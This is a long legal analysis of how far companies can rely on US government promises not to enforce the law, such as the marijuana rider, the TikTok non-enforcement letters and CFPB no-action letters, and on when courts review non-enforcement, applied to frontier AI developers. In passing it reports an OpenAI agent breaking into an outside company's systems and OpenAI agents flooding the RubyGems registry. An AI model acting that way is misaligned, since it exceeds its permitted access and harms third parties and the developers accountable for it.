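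*United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, shows why the rider gave defendants more protection. The court heard ten appeals and petitions from people whom the department had charged with running marijuana stores or growing thousands of plants. The department argued that the rider protected only state governments, because prosecuting a private grower does not stop a state from doing anything. The court disagreed, reasoning that a state law permitting medical marijuana has its practical effect by leaving people unpunished, and that a federal prosecution takes that effect away. It added that spending money on such a prosecution would violate the Constitution, which forbids spending that Congress has not authorized, and that defendants can raise this objection in their own cases.

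The protection applied only to defendants who had strictly complied with every relevant condition of state law, and the court sent the cases back for hearings on whether these defendants had. But the protection still applied after Sessions had withdrawn the memo. In 2020 the same court upheld an order that stopped the government from spending more on prosecuting defendants who had already pleaded guilty, according to Justia's *United States v. Pisarski* (2020).

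The judges in *McIntosh* also warned that marijuana remained a federal crime and that Congress could restore the funding "tomorrow, a year from now, or four years from now". Prosecutors could then charge people for what they had done while the rider was in force, up to five years after the offense. Under a statutory exemption, that conduct would not have been a crime. Riders like this are still common. Price cites a count of more than 200 enforcement bans in House spending bills between 1993 and 2002.

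### TikTok

The same weakness exposed companies to much larger penalties in the case of TikTok. In 2024 Congress prohibited app stores and hosting companies from serving the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The House passed the law by 360 to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18. The penalty was $5,000 per user, so a hosting company that served all 170 million American users risked $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025, and it took effect two days later. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, and its infrastructure providers, Oracle and Akamai, cut off service.

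According to *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025), they restored it the same evening, apparently on informal assurances from the incoming president's campaign. Trump took office the next day and ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept extending the order, and by June had announced the third period of nonenforcement.

Apple and Google, which had less at stake because most users already had the app, waited for a firmer assurance. On February 11 Attorney General Pamela Bondi (2025) wrote to both that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their conduct between January 19 and April 5. She cited her authority over all litigation involving the United States and her power to enter settlements that limit what the executive branch may do later. Both companies then restored the app. Lawfare, a publication on law and national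 security, lists ten companies that received letters from the department, including Amazon, Microsoft and T-Mobile.

The word "irrevocably" probably would not make the promise permanent. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, concluded that the letters would probably not bind a future administration. (Rozenshtein is a law professor who has since taken leave to work at Anthropic.) The letters to Apple and Google also look unlike an ordinary settlement, because they record nothing that either company gave in return. Akamai told its investors that there was "no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability".

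The government can sue the companies over their first violations until January 2030, a year into the next president's term. A later administration may not want to sue Apple over a popular app, and no court has ruled on the letters. But the threat is useful to a president even if he never sues. Rozenshtein points out that Trump himself could reverse course at any time, which gives him leverage over the companies on unrelated matters.

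The statute did offer a more secure route, a single 90-day extension that the president could grant if he certified to Congress that a binding sale was under way. No sale was under way in January 2025, and Trump did not use the extension. In September he signed an order on a deal, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), and TikTok announced the resulting joint venture on January 22, 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* (2026). The statute attaches no consequences to a promise not to sue. It does attach them to a formal certification that a qualifying sale is in progress, and Lawfare argued that this gives the companies a strong defense even if the deal's terms fall short of the law.

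### Letters that changed with the director

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal law on loans and payments, has changed its policy on no-action letters with almost every change of leadership. It adopted its first policy in 2016 and issued only one letter in the first three years, to Upstart, a lender that judged borrowers partly on their education and work history. New leaders widened the program in 2019 and added a sandbox. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counts ten letters and similar orders from the office that ran the program.

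A new director closed both programs in September 2022. In January 2025, days before the change of president, the bureau issued new versions, promising to offer similar approvals to an applicant's competitors so that no single firm would gain an advantage. The bureau's next leadership withdrew the new versions on May 12, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn at once, and the acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", as PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reported.

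Notice and comment did not protect the 2019 policies. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes that the policies went through that process and that the bureau rescinded them in 2022 without it. Politics does not explain every reversal. The bureau ended Upstart's letter in June 2022 because the firm wanted to add many new variables to its lending model, beyond what the letter covered. It withdrew its approval of PayActiv, a company that gives workers early access to wages they have earned, partly because PayActiv had suggested that the bureau endorsed its product. A company whose product changes every few months is probably more likely to lose protection the way Upstart did, because a letter covers only the version of the product it describes.

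### What a company can plead in court

A company that the government sues after such a reversal will want to argue that it relied on what officials told it. This argument invokes estoppel, a doctrine that stops a party from going back on a statement when someone else has reasonably acted on it. Estoppel works well between private parties, but American courts usually reject it against the federal government. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a health care provider had kept Medicare money after the government's own payment agent wrongly advised that it could, and the Supreme Court let the government demand the money back. Price cites an appeals court's observation that the Supreme Court has reversed every ruling it has reviewed that allowed estoppel against the government.

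A narrow exception in criminal cases rests on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. Price derives it from three decisions. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission let witnesses refuse to answer questions under a privilege that state law had removed, and the state then convicted them for refusing. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), police allowed a protest across the street from a courthouse, and the state convicted the protesters of demonstrating near it. In a 1973 case, a chemical company wanted to show that it had relied on an agency's longstanding reading of an environmental statute. The Court threw out the convictions in all three.

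In each case officials had led people to believe that their conduct was legal. Cole instead acknowledged in his memo that marijuana was still a crime and described only which cases prosecutors would pursue. Price argues that this difference matters because Congress, not the president, makes the law. Officials may overlook a violation that has already happened, but if courts protected everyone who relied on a promise about future violations, a president could cancel any statute by promising not to enforce it. English kings once claimed that power, and the US Constitution denies it to presidents by requiring them to execute the laws faithfully.

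The rule can be harsh on people who relied on the government's word, and Price offers only "an uneasy defense" of it. Trump seems to have anticipated the rule in the TikTok order, where he declared that the companies had not violated the law at all, which sounds like an assurance of legality. Rozenshtein (2025), in *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, doubts this would work. The order includes the standard disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights. Reliance must also be reasonable, and companies that cut TikTok off on the day the law took effect evidently understood what it required.

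Fair notice, another part of due process, gives companies somewhat more protection. An agency that changes its policy generally may not punish people for what they did before they could have known of the change. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters because the Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts. Courts have also held agencies to promises that encourage companies to come forward. In a 2014 case that Price describes, the Federal Aviation Administration had announced that it would not seek penalties for certain safety violations if an airline reported and comprehensively fixed them. An appeals court ruled for the airline GoJet, holding that the agency could not depart from that policy.

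Price proposes that courts should also sometimes protect people who relied on a restraint that Congress itself imposed, such as the marijuana rider, because in that case the president has not usurped any power. The *McIntosh* footnote weighs against this proposal, which remains a scholar's argument. Price would still judge each claim on its facts, and he would expect less confusion from well-advised companies than from a small marijuana shop.

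Two other kinds of promise are harder to break. Courts enforce a signed non-prosecution agreement much like a contract, because the defendant has given something in return, usually a guilty plea or cooperation. And once a judge has entered a settlement as a court order, the executive must go back to the judge to end it. TikTok's predecessor accepted such an order in 2019 over its collection of children's data. When the Justice Department later asked a California judge to end the order, he refused to do so on the department's request alone, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

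### How Congress can make guidance dependable

Congress solved much of this problem for employers in 1947. The year before, the Supreme Court had read federal wage law to cover time that many employers had never paid for, and workers filed a flood of claims for back pay. The statute that Congress passed in response includes a defense now found at 29 U.S.C. 259. An employer is not liable for unpaid minimum wages or overtime if it proves three things:

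- it acted in good faith;
- it acted in conformity with a written ruling, approval or interpretation of the Labor Department's wage administrator, or with the administrator's enforcement policy toward employers of its kind;
- it actually relied on that ruling or policy.

The defense holds even if the administrator later withdraws the ruling or a court finds it invalid. Suppose the administrator states in a 2026 letter that employers need not pay for a certain kind of training time, a company follows it, and a new administrator withdraws it in 2029. The company must pay for that training from then on, but it owes nothing for the previous three years, whether the government or its workers sue. Withdrawing the letter affects only the future, as repealing a rule normally does. The administrator can still issue guidance quickly, without notice and comment, and correct it later.

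The defense covers only rulings by the administrator named in the statute, so a company cannot protect itself by getting a reassuring email from a friendly local inspector. A company that follows a ruling it knows to be wrong would also have trouble proving good faith.

The CFPB's sandbox used the same device. The CFPB (2025) described the 2019 version as granting immunity under three statutory safe harbors, which come from the statutes on lending disclosures, credit discrimination and electronic payments, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB issues new fintech sandbox and no-action letter policy*. PayActiv held this kind of approval. When the bureau rescinded it in June 2022, the company lost protection for future conduct, but the Truth in Lending Act protects good-faith conduct that conformed to an approval even after the bureau rescinds it. No such provision protected past conduct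 under Upstart's no-action letter, which ended the same month.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could make the programs themselves more stable by writing them into law, and one bill would have restored the 2019 policies by statute. A provision like section 259 would settle only the companies' exposure for past conduct, and each administration could still change its policy.

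### When the agency never had the power

Long forbearance can also leave the government with less power than it thought it had. Laboratory-developed tests, which include many genetic tests, are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs and runs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintained that these tests were medical devices under a 1976 statute, but for decades it generally did not enforce the device rules against them. A large industry grew up on that understanding.

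In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end its forbearance on laboratory-developed tests in stages over four years. Trade groups for laboratories and pathologists sued, and on March 31, 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that the tests are professional services and that the 1976 statute, which covers physical products, had never given the agency authority over them. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the regulation's earlier wording.

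Everyone had described the FDA's restraint as forbearance, but on the judge's reading the laboratories had no duty for the FDA to set aside. Nobody had found this out for decades because a laboratory has little reason to go to court over a rule that nobody applies to it. The delay also made the FDA's position harder to defend. The Supreme Court has said that it is skeptical when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute, and a power looks new if the agency has held back from using it for decades.

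The laboratories won, so the uncertainty hurt patients who had assumed that the FDA had a power in reserve. The same could happen with general statutes that officials apply to frontier AI. Commerce lifted its June 2026 export control directive to Anthropic before any court had ruled on whether the provisions it cited gave it that power. If officials leave the power unused for ten years and then need it, a court may rule that they never had it.

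### Do statutes last?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is good evidence that a statutory exemption can last. Under the provision, which Congress passed in 1996, a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post, so people harmed by a post usually cannot sue the site. Presidents of both parties have wanted it repealed. In 2020, Trump signed an order asking the Federal Communications Commission to interpret it more narrowly, but the Commission never did. That December he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. Joe Biden called for revoking the provision as a candidate, but as president he revoked only Trump's order. Congress substantially narrowed Section 230 only once in the law's first three decades, in 2018, to allow more lawsuits over sex trafficking.

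The courts have been less consistent than Congress. In 1997 an appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even after a man had told the company about false and damaging posts about him. In 2024 another appeals court allowed a suit against TikTok by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who had died attempting a stunt from a video the app recommended. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Congress had not changed the relevant text in between. A company that relies on an exemption therefore has to watch the courts as well as the legislature, especially when its product does something the drafters did not foresee.

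Section 230's survival proves little about statutes in general, and the TikTok law is a counterexample. It passed by large margins and the Supreme Court upheld it, yet Oracle and Akamai complied for only about half a day, and Apple and Google only until February. The most likely explanation is that Section 230 grants an exemption, while the TikTok law imposes a duty. A website sued by a private person can raise Section 230 itself, and the judge must apply it whatever the president thinks. The TikTok law depends on the Justice Department to collect its penalties, although Rozenshtein notes that Congress designed it to need as little enforcement as possible. A president can therefore suspend a federal duty in practice without changing the statute, but has no similar way to suspend an exemption.

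For frontier AI, Congress should therefore take more care over granting an exemption than over imposing a duty. A mistaken exemption could easily last for decades, while a duty that only federal officials can enforce may lapse with the next election.

### A frontier developer in January 2027

A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and Trump's term runs until January 20, 2029. A change of majority in Congress does not end a promise the executive branch has made. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it cannot order a prosecution, and Trump can veto any new statute. Spending bills give Congress more leverage because the government needs them to operate, and Price notes that Congress can use them to insist on policies a president would otherwise veto. A rider could, for instance, deny money to the task force that challenges state AI laws, but it could not make the Justice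 Department bring a case it has chosen not to bring.

Congress can also give a later administration more time to enforce a law. The April 2024 package of laws that contained the TikTok act extended the time limit for enforcing sanctions violations from five years to ten. Under the Constitution, Congress may extend the deadline for a criminal charge only if that deadline has not already passed.

Enforcement policy after the next president takes office in January 2029 matters more to a developer than policy in January 2027. If a developer breaks a federal law in January 2027 and the usual five-year limit applies, the government can act until January 2032, three years into that president's term. No federal statute places duties specifically on frontier developers, so the government's current restraint concerns general laws, and how far developers can rely on it depends on which law is involved.

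Antitrust law may be the most pressing example, because the September accord commits the companies to develop safety standards together. Competitors who agree on what to release, or when, risk an antitrust case. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that even the possibility of a case may deter developers from sharing test results or agreeing to pause. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued joint guidelines on how competitors could lawfully collaborate. They withdrew them in 2024, the same year that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation. New guidance would help, but the agencies could withdraw it just as quickly. Felstead also considers legislation modeled on existing frameworks for joint research. A modest version would be a clause like section 259, protecting developers for what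 they did in good faith under the agencies' written guidance before the agencies withdrew it.

If an AI agent breaks into an outside company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the Justice Department might tell the developer informally that it will not bring hacking charges. That assurance would be about as reliable as Cole's memo. A signed agreement would be more reliable, though the developer would have to offer something in return, such as cooperation. A published policy of leniency for developers that report incidents and fix the cause would fall in between, and the GoJet ruling gives a developer some basis for holding an agency to such a policy.

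Frontier developers would have difficulty arguing that they misunderstood a promise not to enforce, because they employ specialist lawyers and some have told governments in writing which laws worry them. A court deciding whether they reasonably relied on the promise would probably expect them to have read its disclaimer.

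## Can a court review a decision not to enforce?

A federal court will usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to act against a violator. The people the law protects, and competitors that paid to comply with it, can ask the agency to act, but if it refuses, they normally cannot get a judge to examine its reasons. Courts have made exceptions mainly when an agency announced a general policy of not enforcing a law.

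### The lethal injection case

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to require warnings on the drugs' labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecuting anyone who knowingly supplied them for executions. The agency had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff might use them in a way that caused a slow and painful death. The commissioner refused. He thought the FDA's jurisdiction over executions was unclear, and said he would decline to act even if it were clear, because the agency generally pursued unapproved uses only when it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

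The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people sue an agency whose action harms them, and it counts a failure to act as an action. It makes an exception for matters "committed to agency discretion by law". An appeals court read that exception narrowly and found that the FDA had abused its discretion. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the exception applies when a statute gives judges no meaningful standard for assessing the agency, and that courts should presume it applies whenever an agency refuses to enforce.

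Rehnquist's main reason was that an agency knows more than a court about whether somebody broke the law, whether the agency would win, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, all of which it has to judge when choosing cases. He added that a refusal to enforce does not take away anyone's liberty or property, while an enforcement action does and also gives judges something definite to examine. He compared the refusal to a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which American law leaves to the executive branch.

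Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win, but only because it had a good reason for not acting, which was that it had more pressing problems than a practice affecting about 200 prisoners. He wanted courts to review refusals to enforce and defer to agencies that explained their priorities honestly. He hoped lawyers would come to see the presumption against review as "a relic of a particular factual setting", but it became the general rule.

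The majority did leave some ways around it:

- Congress may have given the agency criteria for enforcement. In an earlier case, a statute stated that the labor secretary "shall" sue over a union election if he found probable cause of a violation, and the Court allowed review of his refusal.
- The agency may have refused solely because it believed it had no jurisdiction.
- The agency may have "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its duties under the statute.

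The Court endorsed only the exception for statutory criteria and left the other two open in a footnote. Its example of possible abdication was a 1973 case about a federal department that kept funding segregated schools and colleges. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan suggested other possible exceptions, including when an agency refuses to enforce a regulation still in force or refuses to act in return for a bribe.

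An agency can easily avoid the jurisdiction exception, which applies only when a refusal rests "solely" on the agency's belief that it lacks jurisdiction. In *Chaney*, the FDA doubted its jurisdiction but also claimed discretion, and the Court let the refusal stand. An agency's lawyers can add a claim of discretion to almost any refusal letter.

### One refusal or a general policy

Nine years later, in *Crowley Caribbean Transport, Inc. v. Pena* (1994), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, distinguished individual refusals to enforce from general enforcement policies. Crowley carried freight on US-flag ships to Panama's Atlantic coast. Lykes, a subsidized rival, planned to send foreign-flag ships to a Pacific port ninety minutes away by truck. A 1936 statute barred subsidized lines from using foreign ships to compete with essential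 American services unless the maritime administrator granted a waiver. He told Lykes it didn't need one because the ports were on different trade routes, so the services did not compete.

The judges could not tell whether the administrator's letter protected Lykes from prosecution. If it didn't, Crowley had lost nothing. If it did, the letter was a refusal to enforce in one case, and *Chaney* shielded it from review even though the administrator's reason was purely legal and a judge could easily have checked it. The court relied on a 1987 Supreme Court ruling in which the justices noted that prosecutors often drop cases because they think the law won't support a conviction, and that no court reviews those decisions. The same appeals court had been more willing to review in *International Union v. Brock* (1986), where it left the Labor Department's refusal alone but reviewed the new statutory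 interpretations the department had announced with it.

The judges in the shipping case treated general policies of non-enforcement differently from individual decisions not to enforce. A general policy is more likely to rest on a reading of the statute than on the facts of one case. It carries more risk that the agency is abdicating its duties, and the agency usually explains it clearly enough for a court to assess. The judges added that a letter to one company might count as a general policy if it set out the agency's approach to a broad class.

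An agency that announces its forbearance publicly therefore risks a lawsuit, which it could mostly avoid by granting the same relief quietly, company by company. This would be hard for an agency that regulates thousands of firms, but half a dozen letters could cover nearly every frontier AI developer. A court might treat the letters as a general policy, but a challenger would first have to find them.

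### The e-cigarette case

The best-known successful challenge to a nonenforcement policy concerned vaping. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires companies to get the FDA's authorization before they sell a new tobacco product. In 2016 the FDA extended the act to about 25,000 more products, including e-cigarettes and cigars. From that August, any of these that were new and already on the market violated the act. Even the health groups that later sued accepted that companies needed some time. The 2016 rule gave companies 12 to 24 months to apply and allowed one more year for the FDA to decide. The FDA rejected indefinite leniency at that point because it could put young people at risk.

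In August 2017 the agency postponed the application deadline to 2021 for cigars and to 2022 for most e-cigarettes, and let companies keep selling until it had decided on their applications, however long that took. It announced these changes in guidance and took no comments beforehand.

E-cigarettes had been the most popular nicotine product among American teenagers since 2014. The number of high-school students who reported using them rose by more than 75% between 2017 and 2018, and the number of middle-school students by nearly 50%. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner published those figures in October 2018 and called the rise an epidemic. Youth use rose again in 2019 and fell sharply in 2020.

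These figures don't show that the deferral caused the surge. Under the previous timetable, an e-cigarette maker had until November 2018 to apply and could have kept selling for another year, so most of the products would have been on sale during the steepest rise anyway. The later drop also appeared in a federal survey in early 2020, before any application was due under the court's eventual order.

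The American Academy of Pediatrics, other health groups and several doctors sued the FDA in 2018. Judge Paul Grimm of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled for them in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). The FDA relied heavily on *Chaney*, but Grimm found the tobacco statute different. It bans sales without authorization and provides that the FDA "shall" decide each application within 180 days, whereas the drug statute in *Chaney* only authorized the agency to investigate. He concluded that the FDA had suspended a whole approval process, which amounted to changing the law.

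Grimm also held that the policy would fail even as an enforcement decision, because it was an abdication. Agencies have discretion so that they can use limited resources on some violations rather than others, he reasoned, and the FDA had made no such choice. He likened the policy to prosecutors announcing that they would charge nobody with a particular offense for some years. He also found that the FDA should at least have taken comments first, since the guidance in effect amended the statute's requirements. He struck down the guidance in May 2019.

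That left thousands of products on the market with their deadlines already past. The health groups asked for a new deadline of 120 days and quarterly reports to the court. The FDA warned that such a short deadline could empty the shelves and send former smokers back to cigarettes, and suggested ten months instead. In July the Maryland court adopted the FDA's timetable. Companies had ten months to apply, and those that did could keep selling for up to a year while the FDA reviewed their products. The FDA could still exempt products case by case for good cause. Grimm declined to require the reports, and the pandemic later pushed the deadline back to September 2020.

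Under the order, companies that missed the deadline would face enforcement "in the FDA's discretion", so the agency did not have to pursue any of them. The pediatricians won on almost every point, but what they got was a shorter period of forbearance with a fixed end, on a schedule the agency had proposed. A court would normally have just sent the matter back to the agency. Grimm set a deadline because he thought the circumstances extraordinary, partly because manufacturers had filed so few applications without one.

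Other judges may not follow him. *Holidays and Red Herrings*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, described the ruling as going against a "tidal wave" of decisions that refused to order the FDA to enforce. The ruling's reasoning is also weak for companies that never apply, because the 180-day limit starts only when an application arrives. *Chaney* had held that a ban on unapproved drugs does not by itself give courts a standard for deciding when the agency must act on violations.

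### When guidance counts as final

The Administrative Procedure Act allows suits only over final agency action. Under the usual test, from a 1997 Supreme Court case, the agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences. Guidance often fails the second requirement, and the FDA pointed out that its e-cigarette guidance contained the standard disclaimer that it was not binding.

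Grimm looked at the practical effect instead. Companies could immediately plan on selling for years without review, and the health groups bore the burden. But other courts have held that guidance was not final when it imposed no obligations, or that staff letters marked as advisory did not represent the agency's final position. Challengers therefore have a much better chance against a definite policy issued in the agency's own name than against an ordinary no-action letter from staff.

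### Who has the right to sue

A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023) made standing a serious obstacle to suits over nonenforcement. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana sued under two statutes providing that the department "shall" arrest certain other people. The trial court found that the policy cost the states money, including for prisons and health care.

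The Supreme Court ruled against the states by eight votes to one. Writing for five justices, Brett Kavanaugh accepted that the costs were an injury but said it was not a kind that courts have traditionally remedied. He relied on a 1973 case about a state's failure to prosecute nonpayment of child support, in which the Court had held that nobody has a legally recognized interest in the prosecution of someone else. He feared that otherwise people would sue over lax enforcement of drug laws, gun laws and many other laws. He suggested that the states could turn to Congress or to elections.

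The word "shall" was not enough for the states to win. Kavanaugh wrote that a court would need at least a stronger sign from Congress, such as a provision authorizing particular plaintiffs to sue and judges to order more arrests, and he did not say whether even that would be enough. He left open whether courts could review a case in which the executive branch had wholly abandoned a statute. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices who rejected the states' suit on a different ground, asked why a proven financial loss should not count and pointed out that the president's discretion covers all federal law, not just arrests and prosecutions.

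The pediatricians had claimed standing because the academy spent about 2,000 extra hours on e-cigarette work and because the groups lacked product information that FDA review would have made public. In 2024, in a case about an abortion pill, the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. The claim about information has a better chance of surviving, because the Tobacco Control Act requires the FDA to publish some of its findings.

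TikTok's case probably comes closer to abandonment than the arrest policy did, since the Justice Department promised not to enforce an entire statute. But a challenger would still have to show an injury that a court could remedy. A rival app might claim lost advertising revenue, but it would have to explain why that differs from the states' financial losses.

### When an agency ends its forbearance

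Courts have sometimes been more willing to review the end of forbearance than its start. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let people who had come to the country illegally as children apply for renewable two-year protection from deportation and for permission to work. The department ended the program in 2017 after the attorney general concluded that it was unlawful.

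In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the government argued that dropping a nonenforcement policy is as unreviewable as adopting one. The Supreme Court held that it could review the end of DACA, which protected some immigrants brought to the country as children from deportation, because the program also gave them benefits such as work permits and eligibility for Medicare. By five votes to four, it then found the department's reasons inadequate. The department's legal objection to DACA concerned the benefits, but it had also ended the protection from deportation without considering whether to keep it. It had also failed to weigh how much about 700,000 people relied on the program.

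Reliance thus mattered here in a way it usually does not in a plea of estoppel, but only as a factor the department had to consider. The department could try again with better reasons. By this logic, Attorney General Sessions could probably withdraw the marijuana memo without review, because the memo had only told prosecutors what to prioritize and gave no one a permit or benefit.

In 2023 a federal appeals court ordered a temporary block on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's withdrawal of a no-action letter from PredictIt, a market for bets on politics, because the agency had not explained its decision. An AI developer that lost such a letter would have a similar argument, at least in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states that court covers. A member of the public who objected to the original letter would have a much weaker case.

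### Agency readings and statutory exemptions

An agency can also relieve a company by deciding that the law does not cover it. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made such decisions harder to defend in court. In that case, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view, and Congress can still leave a matter to the agency's judgment.

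The ruling did not change *Chaney*, because choosing which violators to pursue is not an interpretation of the law. It does affect exemptions that agencies create by defining statutory terms. The trial judge in the Panama shipping case had upheld the administrator's view of "competes" as reasonable; a judge who reached that question today would have to decide independently what the word means. A court would review the fictional Testing Bureau's rule that a "release" excludes modest updates in the same way. An agency's promise not to pursue a company is now less vulnerable in court than a declaration that the law does not apply, although the declaration is worth more to the company.

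*Loper Bright* also limits agencies that want to regulate AI under old statutes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation before agencies could require approval for AI models.

Courts treat a statutory exemption differently from either kind of agency relief. They interpret its limits whenever a party to a lawsuit invokes it, but they rarely question whether it was a good idea. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an exemption from cable television rules for systems serving buildings under common ownership, because Congress could have had a rational reason for the distinction, even if nobody had stated it. A developer just above California's $500 million revenue line could therefore litigate what counts as revenue, but would almost certainly lose an argument that the line should be $600 million.

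Courts are stricter when an exemption favors some speech over other speech. Congress had banned automated calls to cell phones but exempted calls collecting government-backed debts. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the exemption and kept the ban, so the favored callers lost their protection. The lead opinion said they should not be liable for calls made while the exemption was in force, which is more than a company can usually expect when an agency ends its forbearance.

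### Suing over voluntary review and the accord

An outsider who wants to challenge the government's current approach to frontier AI in court faces a more basic obstacle than *Chaney*. Courts can order an agency to act only where the law requires it to, and no federal law requires anyone to test a model, review it before release or hire an auditor.

| Event | Who might sue | Act they would challenge | Likely outcome |
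|---|---|---|---|
| A developer skips voluntary review | A safety group | None, since no agency had to act | Dismissal |
| The NSA director labels a model "covered" | The developer | The label | Probably dismissal, since the developer may still release the model |
| Commerce requires an export license | The developer | The requirement | An order blocking it, if Commerce clearly exceeded its powers |
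| A signatory of the accord hires no auditor | A rival that hired one | None, since the accord binds nobody | Dismissal |
| The FTC drops a case about a false audit claim | A customer | The decision to drop it | Dismissal under *Chaney* |
| The FTC announces that it will ignore all such claims | A customer or rival with a provable loss | The policy | At best, an order setting the policy aside |

Export controls are harder for a developer to challenge in court than they appear. A license requirement is coercive, so *Chaney* would not shield it from review, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. In June 2026, Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statute, not merely that it had acted unreasonably. OpenAI had even less to challenge,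 and would have had to prove that officials had threatened it.

No one could use the Administrative Procedure Act against the president over the accord either, because he is not an "agency" under that act. The FTC is one, but the FTC Act directs it to bring a case when a proceeding appears to be in the public interest, which leaves a judge little to enforce. Even if a plaintiff defeated a general FTC policy, the agency could still choose its cases, as in the pediatricians' case.

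A group could instead petition an agency to write a rule. Courts review refusals to make rules, though only lightly, and Kavanaugh distinguished such cases from the arrest policy in *United States v. Texas*. Massachusetts won such a case in 2007 over greenhouse gases from cars, but the Clean Air Act had given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate those emissions. An agency petitioned today to require model testing could probably answer, correctly, that it has no power to do so.

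### Challenging the European Commission

The EU has a statute, so the question there is whether anyone can make the Commission enforce it. The EU treaties allow an action for failure to act, but the applicant must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. Private parties can then sue only over a measure that the Commission should have addressed to them, or one that would have concerned them directly and individually. Someone harmed by a model who wants the Commission to fine its provider would struggle to meet that condition, because the decision would be addressed to the provider.

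Complainants have stronger rights in competition law. Under a 1992 judgment, the Commission may set priorities and need not investigate every complaint, but it must examine each one carefully and explain any rejection, which the complainant can challenge in court. The AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model lodge a complaint against its provider, but it does not specify the Commission's duties to them, so they would have to argue by analogy with competition law.

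The operators of RubyGems, the software registry that OpenAI's agents flooded in May 2026, lack even that right unless they also build on OpenAI's models. They can send the Commission information, and a panel of independent scientists can send it formal alerts, but the Commission decides whether to open a case. If the Commission fined OpenAI, the company could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. A complainant who won in court could expect the Commission to give a reasoned answer, but not necessarily to impose a fine.

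## Does federal restraint stop states and private plaintiffs?

Federal restraint rarely stops a state from regulating or an injured person from suing under state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute or rule displaces any state law that conflicts with it. But when an agency decides to leave something alone, there is usually no federal law on the point for state law to conflict with.

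Congress can displace state law by writing a preemption clause into a statute. Even without one, courts find preemption when Congress has taken over a whole subject, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress or an agency was trying to achieve. To use an agency's inaction as a defense against state law, a company usually has to argue the last of these, called obstacle preemption.

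### Propellers, airbags and seat belts

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats did not bar a state-law suit over an engine that lacked one. Jeanne Sprietsma had fallen from a motorboat in 1995 and been killed by its propeller, and her husband sued the engine's maker in an Illinois court. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the Coast Guard's decision barred the claim. The Coast Guard, which sets federal safety standards for boats, had decided against a requirement in 1990 because the accident data did not justify a federal rule and no single guard suited every boat, not because it thought states should leave engine makers alone. The boat safety statute also preserved claims under state law.

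The Supreme Court had accepted in earlier cases that a federal decision not to regulate can displace state law as fully as a rule does, if officials with authority over the subject decided that nobody should regulate it. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) was close to such a case. Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she sued Honda for not installing an airbag. Federal rules at the time required only some new cars to have automatic protection and let manufacturers choose the type. The Transportation Department wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, so that costs would fall and drivers would get used to them. The Court held, five to four, that a state-law duty to install airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

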